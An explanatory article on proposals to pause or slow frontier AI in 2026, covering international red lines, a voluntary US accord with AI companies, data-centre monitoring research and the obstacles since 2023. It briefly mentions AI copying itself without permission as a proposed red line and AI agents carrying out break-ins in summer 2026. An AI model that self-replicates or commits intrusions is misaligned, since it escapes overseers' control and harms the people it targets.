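In September 2025, supporters of the call for red lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a few things that AI must never do. They suggested examples such as controlling nuclear weapons and copying itself without permission. With less than a month left, governments have not announced an agreement, and Trump's rejection of global rules makes one very unlikely before the deadline.

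Part of the list has some support. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a year later, under Trump, the United States voted against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command.

Red lines should be easier to accept than a pause, because they let most development continue. But some would be hard to enforce in time. A developer may not discover that a model can copy itself until after training it, when the dangerous model already exists.

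The American government has so far chosen voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord under which each company would strengthen its internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Rugaber and colleagues found that the companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures. The signatories said it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

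Governments may be more willing to accept the Pacing the Frontier proposal, since they can fund research on inspecting data centres without agreeing to stop anything. The research would also let them start a pause sooner if they later decided on one, because secure monitoring built into the chips is probably still years away.

### What has changed since 2023

| Obstacle | 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
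| AI companies | None paused after the open letter | Anthropic and OpenAI support tools for a slowdown and have slowed some work |
| American government | Voluntary promises, then compulsory reports on the largest training runs | Rejects limits and relies on a voluntary accord |
| Chinese government | Signed an international declaration on AI risks | Warns more strongly about loss of control but does not support slowing down |
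| Contact between the two | No regular official talks on AI | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Public opinion | Majorities for a pause or slowdown | Majorities remain, and AI has become an election issue |
| Annual capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | About $150 billion | Up to about $740 billion planned |
| Antitrust law | Nobody had sued over a slowdown | A lawsuit is under way |

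A pause is politically impossible in the near future, because an international pause needs both the American and Chinese governments, and neither wants one. But several obstacles have weakened. For example, two leading AI companies now support preparations for a slowdown, which a sceptic in 2023 could have said would never happen.

The American government's attitude could change fastest because it depends so much on Donald Trump, who spoke against global rules one day and for joint guardrails the next. Another president could also reverse his policy, as Trump did in January 2025 when he revoked Biden's reporting rule for large training runs. The rivalry with China will probably last much longer, although the United States and the Soviet Union limited some weapons during a worse rivalry.

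A serious accident might persuade governments to accept a pause, but events in 2026 give little reason to expect it. After AI agents carried out a series of break-ins that summer, the companies slowed some of their work within weeks, while Trump praised their "self-policing" and promised not to slow AI development.

Spending on AI is rising, and each new contract makes a pause more expensive. Trump's term ends in January 2029, but OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027. A successor who wanted a pause might therefore have to negotiate it when models are much more capable and far more money is at stake.
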